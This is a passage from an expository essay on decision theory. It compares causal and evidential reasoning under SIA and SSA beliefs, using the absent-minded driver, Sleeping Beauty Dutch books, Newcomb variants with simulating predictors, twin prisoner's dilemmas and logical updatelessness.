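In the 2008 draft, a driver with SSA beliefs updates his beliefs about both the coin and his location. A trip on which he continues at the first junction also includes the second, so he assigns only half of that trip's probability to being at the first. If he supposes that he is at the first junction, he should therefore think that a coin with chance b of landing on "continue" will do so with probability b/(2 − b), which is 1/3 for a fair coin.

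This rules out the answer of 0.74, because a causal driver who expects to use that coin now values always exiting and always continuing at about 1.49 each, but tossing the coin at only 1.32. Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, argues that no coin is stable for such a driver, because whatever coin he expects to use, his best response is to always exit or always continue.

The two pairings that give 2/3 also differ from each other. The evidential driver with SSA beliefs strictly prefers 2/3 to any other chance. The causal driver with SIA beliefs, if he expects to use 2/3, finds every chance worth 8/5 and so is indifferent between them. Schwarz asks how he could then be certain that he will choose 2/3. This is a good objection to using CDT+SIA to reach a decision, but it has less force against using CDT+SIA as a test, since the driver may have settled on 2/3 in the bar.

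### Dutch books

Philosophers working on Sleeping Beauty had arrived at the same two pairings by studying *Dutch books*, sets of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against SSA beliefs. Before Beauty goes to sleep, a bookie sells her a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. At each waking, he sells her another that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. If she uses CDT and SSA, she thinks every bet is fair. But after tails she buys the second bet twice, so she loses 5 however the coin lands.

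If she uses EDT and SSA, she refuses the second bet. She gives heads and tails equal probability and reasons that buying the bet would gain her 10 after heads but lose her 20 after tails.

Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that CDT+SIA and EDT+SSA both protect Beauty from Dutch books. Suppose a bet offered at every waking would gain her X(w) in world w, where she wakes N(w) times. Under either pairing, she accepts it when

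Σ P(w) N(w) X(w) > 0.

With CDT+SIA, the factor N(w) comes from Beauty's beliefs, and with EDT+SSA it comes from the number of bets she expects to make. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this difference to defend the answer 1/2. It argues that Hitchcock's bets are a problem only for causal reasoners and that CDT is unsuited to Beauty's situation.

Conitzer noticed that Briggs's proof assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking. In his variant, she wakes on both days and sees only the colour of her room. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and another decides whether Tuesday's is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. When she wakes in a white room, three of the four colour sequences remain possible: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains one white waking, so SIA and SSA both assign each sequence a probability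 of 1/3.

Before the experiment, the bookie offers Beauty a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if there is a grey room. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another that costs 24 and pays 33 if there is no grey room. If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 in every case.

A causal reasoner refuses the second bet because it costs 24 and pays 22 on average. An evidential reasoner in a white room thinks that if she accepts, she would also accept in a black one, because the two situations are symmetric. She gains 9 twice if there is no grey room, which has probability 2/3, and loses 24 if there is one. Her expected gain is 4, so she accepts. But accepting the second bet loses 3 on average when judged from the start. She misses this because being in a white room rules out the sequence black then grey, in which accepting in the black room would have cost her money.

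Oesterheld's theorem still holds because his agent assumes that its behaviour on other observations stays fixed. Under that assumption, Beauty expects to lose 2 by accepting in the white room, so she refuses. But Conitzer thinks an evidential reasoner has no good reason to assume this. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we should also expect her to be kind to people on her right. Oesterheld acknowledged that his result fails once the agent takes such connections into account. Taylor's theorem doesn't have this weakness, because CDT treats all other choices as fixed anyway.

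### The difficulty of finding a policy

Taylor hoped for a fast algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Such algorithms exist for a single agent with perfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding a best policy is NP-hard when the agent has imperfect recall, even if there is only one observation and the agent makes at most three choices. A fast algorithm for this task would therefore also give fast algorithms for a huge range of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

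Finding a policy that passes is easier than finding the best one. Checking a policy is quick because it only requires comparing the scores of the available actions. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an agent can search for a passing policy by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting its probabilities in the direction that increases expected utility.

Finding a policy that passes can take a long time if the agent wants great precision. Under a mild condition on how rarely an observation can occur, the problem is complete for a class called CLS (continuous local search). It is therefore as hard as any problem in that class, which includes many searches by gradual improvement, and researchers know of no fast algorithm for the class as a whole. However, the problem is probably not NP-hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* also reports a fast algorithm for coarser precision, where the running time may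 be polynomial in one divided by the permitted error. Finding even a coarse approximation of the best policy is NP-hard.

Gradient ascent can also lead an agent to the wrong policy. In Dai's variant, a driver who starts with p above 1/4 ends up always continuing, and one who starts below 1/4 ends up always exiting. If he picks his starting point uniformly at random, he reaches the best policy three times out of four. He can try several starting points and keep the result with the highest value from the start, but in a large problem he may be unable to tell whether a better one remains. Tewolde and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any passing policy reaches a given value.

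Finding the best policy is easier when the agent has few actions to choose from. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes an algorithm that repeatedly divides the space of policies and checks whether each region contains a solution. If the total number of actions across all observations is fixed, the algorithm finds a nearly best policy in polynomial time. For example, a driver who can only exit or continue could use it on a highway with a thousand identical junctions.

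## How to apply the test to problems with predictors

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

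EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, since doing so is good evidence that it contains the money. CDT normally recommends taking both boxes, since the agent can no longer affect what the opaque box contains and the other box adds $1,000. Judged from the start, the best policy is to take only the opaque box, which a causal reasoner seems unable to endorse.

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* removes the conflict by assuming that the predictor runs a copy of the agent to make its forecast. To put such a problem into Taylor's model, we replace the prediction with a state in which the agent chooses. We give this state the same observation as the real choice, so the agent's policy treats the two alike. We then let the simulated choice determine what the real agent faces, and apply the CDT+SIA test as usual.

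### Three worked cases

In Newcomb's problem, every run now contains one simulated choice and one real one, so SIA gives each a probability of 1/2. If the agent is in the simulation, taking one box adds $1,000,000 to what the real agent will receive. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore ahead by

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

This lead is the same whatever policy the agent follows, so always taking one box is the only policy that passes. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) gets the same figure. It also finds that under EDT the lead is almost twice as large when the simulation is nearly perfect, because EDT counts both choices.

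*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that even a small probability of being simulated is enough to favor one-boxing when the possible gain is a thousand times the possible loss. With Newcomb's figures, one-boxing has the higher expected value when that probability exceeds 1/1001.

Now suppose both boxes are transparent. The small one contains $100, and the large one contains $1,000 when it is full. The predictor simulates the agent facing a full large box. If the simulated agent takes only that box, the predictor fills the real one, and otherwise leaves it empty. An agent that assumes the full box it sees is real will take both boxes, because $1,100 is more than $1,000. EDT also recommends taking both, because once the agent sees the money, its choice is no longer evidence about whether the box is full. An agent that takes both boxes when it sees a full one will always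 find the real large box empty and leave with $100.

Let p be the agent's chance of taking one box when it sees a full one, and assume it takes both when the large box is empty. In the simulation, taking one box means the real agent will face a full box, which is worth 1000p + 1100(1 − p), or 1100 − 100p. Taking both means it will face an empty one, worth 100. So one-boxing gains 1000 − 100p in the simulation. In reality it loses 100, but the real agent sees a full box only p times per run on average. With unnormalised weights, one-boxing is ahead by

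(1000 − 100p) − 100p = 1000 − 200p.

This is at least 800, so one-boxing is always better. The weights are 1 for the simulation and p for reality, as for the absent-minded driver's two junctions. An agent that always took both boxes could conclude that it was in the simulation if it saw a full box.

The third case comes from a post called *Counterfactual Mugging*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. To apply the recipe, we suppose that on heads the predictor runs the agent through the request and watches what it does. Each run then contains exactly one request, which is simulated on heads and real on tails. An agent that hears the request gives each a probability of 1/2, so paying is ahead by

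1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950.

### Updating without losing the other branch

Counterfactual mugging is a standard argument for UDT. For an agent that has updated on the coin landing tails, paying just loses $100. A UDT agent pays because it chose its policy without updating on the coin.

The CDT+SIA agent also pays, but it updates fully on having heard the request. It would hear the same request in the simulation, so the request doesn't show that the coin landed tails or that the agent is outside the simulation. This uncertainty leads the agent to pay, whereas a UDT agent pays because it refuses to update.

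This doubt requires changing the original story, in which the agent knows that the predictor is absolutely honest. The simulated agent is told that the coin landed tails when it landed heads, so the recipe needs a predictor that is honest only with the real agent. UDT doesn't need this change, and it recommends paying however the predictor makes its forecast.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) use a different method to account for the other branch. Their agent rules out histories that contradict its observations, but it includes the value of those histories as a fixed amount in its later calculations. This helps keep those calculations consistent with the ones it made at the start. The agent also judges each policy by the worst case among the hypotheses it takes seriously. In Newcomb's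 problem, it chooses the best strategy without believing that it might be a simulation.

### What the simulation has to be like

The recipe requires the simulated agent to see exactly what the real one sees. If the simulation had a visible flaw, such as a flickering light, the agent could take one box whenever the light flickered and both boxes otherwise, and collect $1,001,000 every time. This policy passes the test and is the best one, so Taylor's theorem still holds. But the predictor would always be wrong, so this would no longer be Newcomb's problem.

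The test is harder to apply when two agents' choices are correlated even though the agents can tell themselves apart. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who reason alike but wear differently coloured shoes, and who must each decide whether to cooperate with the other. Each twin knows from her shoes which one she is. If she considers only the places she could be given what she sees, CDT may reject the policy that is best for her when judged from the start.

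The simulated agent must also care about the real agent's money. In Taylor's model it does, because each run has a single final payoff, which the agent values the same way wherever it is. Neal considers an agent that cares only about itself and expects that, if it is simulated, the predictor will switch it off whatever it does. Its choice then matters to it only if it is real, so it should decide as if it were real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

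Neal thinks this indifference would be bizarre, because the agent can never be sure it isn't the real one. He also doubts that it is coherent, since people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about exactly who they are now would have no reason to care about their own future. This argument is persuasive for a copy that differs only slightly from the original. But it concerns what to value, which neither CDT nor SIA determines.

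Even when both assumptions hold, the predictor's method matters. Neal describes one who runs three simulations and goes with the majority. A simulated choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of taking one box. There are three simulated agents for every real one, so one-boxing is ahead by

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

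If p = 1, this is negative. The other two simulations already guarantee the million, so the agent does better by taking the extra $1,000, and always one-boxing fails the test. The best policy is to take one box with probability about 0.99983, which has an expected value eight cents above $1,000,000.

With three simulations, two bad policies also pass the test. One is always taking both boxes, which is worth only $1,000. One-boxing in a single simulation can't change the majority, so a causal reasoner has no reason to depart from this policy. The other is one-boxing with a probability of about 0.00017, which is the worst policy available. With one simulation, only the best policy passed, but three simulations require the agent to coordinate with itself, as in Dai's variant of the driver's problem.

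### Predictors that do not run the agent

Most ways of predicting people do not involve simulating them. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor predicts choices with 80% accuracy from facts such as church membership, library loans or bowling scores. He argues that someone who knew exactly how these facts were connected to their choice would take both boxes, whatever the connections were, so someone who doesn't know the connections should take both boxes too. Neal thinks CDT recommends taking one box only when the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, which he considers the only way to achieve nearly perfect accuracy.

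Cooper and colleagues explore the opposite view. They suggest that an agent should perhaps think it might be the prediction even if the predictor doesn't run a simulation of it. Their reason is that whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves. They then ask how far this idea extends.

In Newcomb's problem with a 75% accurate predictor, the expected value before the game begins is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. We can model the predictor as tossing a coin, then filling the box at random on heads and simulating the agent on tails. The agent could then be making a real choice after heads, a real choice after tails or a simulated choice after tails, and SIA makes these equally likely. The agent therefore has a 1/3 probability of being simulated, and CDT favors one-boxing by about $332,667 in expected value. Under SSA, the probability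 is 1/4 and the difference is $249,250.

Both rules recommend one box here, as they do in the three worked cases. They disagree only when the predictor is barely better than chance. One-boxing is the best policy if the accuracy is above 50.05%, and a causal reasoner with SIA beliefs switches to one box at exactly this point. A causal reasoner with SSA beliefs keeps taking both boxes until the accuracy reaches about 50.1%.

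The arithmetic works whether or not the coin and the simulation exist, but it is less clear that an agent could believe in them. An agent that knows the forecast came from bowling scores has no evidence that it might be inside a simulation, so a probability of 1/3 looks as if it was chosen to get the right answer.

There is also a dispute about the right answer. Cooper and colleagues judge policies from the start by EDT's standard, counting everything correlated with a policy. They acknowledge that if the forecast depends on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal reasoner who picks a policy at any later time will still prefer to take both boxes.

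### Twins who depend on each other

Cooper and colleagues' general model includes *dependants*, parts of the world whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins. Dorothea chooses once whether to cooperate or defect. Theodora chooses twice, forgetting her first choice before she makes the second. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only Theodora defects.

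Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Across the two occasions there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so SIA gives Dorothea a probability of 1/7 of being the real one.

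If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, and it then changes Theodora's chance of cooperating on that occasion by 2/3. This is worth 3 to Dorothea if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion. With unnormalised weights, cooperating is ahead by

24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2.

Three policies pass:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Value from the start |
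|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The best policy is cooperating with probability 0.88, and the worst is cooperating with probability 0.36. Always cooperating and always defecting are both worth 2.08, but always cooperating fails the test.

This method works only if simulations can reproduce the dependence. Suppose a dependant looks at a fixed number of actions drawn from the agent's policy and responds to them. The probability of each set of draws is a product of the agent's action probabilities, so the probability of each response is a polynomial in those probabilities with nonnegative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues prove that the converse also holds, so simulations can reproduce exactly the dependences that have this form.

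A dependant that cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p) does not qualify. It never cooperates if the agent always defects, so it must defect whenever every draw is a defection. But when p = 1/2, 4p(1 − p) is 1, so the dependant must always cooperate, even though any fixed number of draws could all be defections.

Some dependences are not polynomial. In another version of the twins' problem, medication makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time, so if she tries to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). Dorothea's best policy is to try to cooperate every time.

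Cooper and colleagues handle this case by using the fact that the CDT+SIA test depends only on the effects of small changes to the policy. A model of the dependence therefore only has to give the right rate of change at the policy being tested. They multiply the SIA weight of each place by a number that reflects how strongly the dependant there responds to the agent's policy. With one choice of these numbers, Dorothea has probability 1/6 of being herself and 5/6 of being Theodora. If she cooperates, she loses 2 in the first case and gains an average of 0.6 in the second, so her expected gain from cooperating is 1/6.

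This method works whenever the dependence is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined rate of change at every policy. The best policy then always passes the test. But infinitely many choices of the extra numbers are allowed. The same policies pass under every choice, while the probability Dorothea assigns to being her sister varies. It is hard to see how all of these probabilities could be reasonable beliefs about where she is.

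### Where no rule of belief helps

Cooper and colleagues also describe a problem in which the dependence is discontinuous. An agent receives a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned the wine if the agent's policy gave any positive probability to drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink.

An agent that follows this policy knows that the wine is good. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is somehow standing in for the predictor, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink in any case. Drinking therefore looks better, so the best policy fails the test.

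The argument needs only two modest conditions on the agent's beliefs, not SIA itself. The agent must give some probability to being the real drinker and think its choice affects what that drinker does, and it must give no probability to situations that its policy rules out. Cooper and colleagues prove that no way of assigning beliefs that meets both conditions can make CDT accept the best policy here. Taylor's proof relies on small changes of policy having small effects, but here any chance of drinking, however small, raises the probability of poison from 0 to 1. A predictor running a fixed number of simulations could not reliably distinguish a tiny chance from none.

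The simulated and real agents must also make their chance draws independently. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box the simulated agent doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. With independent draws, the agent does best to pick a box at random, for an average profit of 50 cents. But if the simulation's draw always matches the real one, any box the agent takes is empty, so it should take neither. A causal reasoner who expects to take neither thinks each box contains $1.50 on average, so it wants to buy one.

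### Agents that can work out the prediction

Taylor's post ends with a kind of problem it leaves unsolved, in which the agent can simulate the predictor. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has much more computing power than the predictor and can calculate the forecast before it chooses. Whatever the forecast is, taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can foresee that the agent will take both boxes for this reason, and leave the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent that predictably took one box without calculating the forecast would get $1,000,000.

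This is like the transparent version of the problem, except that the agent learns what is in the box by calculating instead of looking. In the transparent version, the agent could doubt what it saw because it might be in a simulation run by the predictor. Here there is no such simulation, and the agent can hardly doubt a correct calculation.

To do well, the agent would have to choose as if it had not yet done the calculation, which researchers call *logical updatelessness*. UDT normally compares policies using fixed starting probabilities. These are straightforward to set for a coin toss, but it is unclear what they should be for mathematical facts, because an agent's opinions about those facts change as it thinks.

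*Predictable exploration* discusses a proposal to let an earlier stage of the agent's reasoning choose the policy. At that stage the agent has not worked out the forecast, but it can already trust the predictor to be right, so it has a reason to choose one-boxing. It is hard to decide how early this stage should be. It must come before the agent works out the forecast, but if it comes too early, the agent may not know enough to choose a sensible policy, or even to recognise that the predictor is reliable.

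An agent of this kind also has to keep following the earlier choice after it learns more. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents preserve their own properties over time and sketches some basic results for agents that use several versions of UDT.
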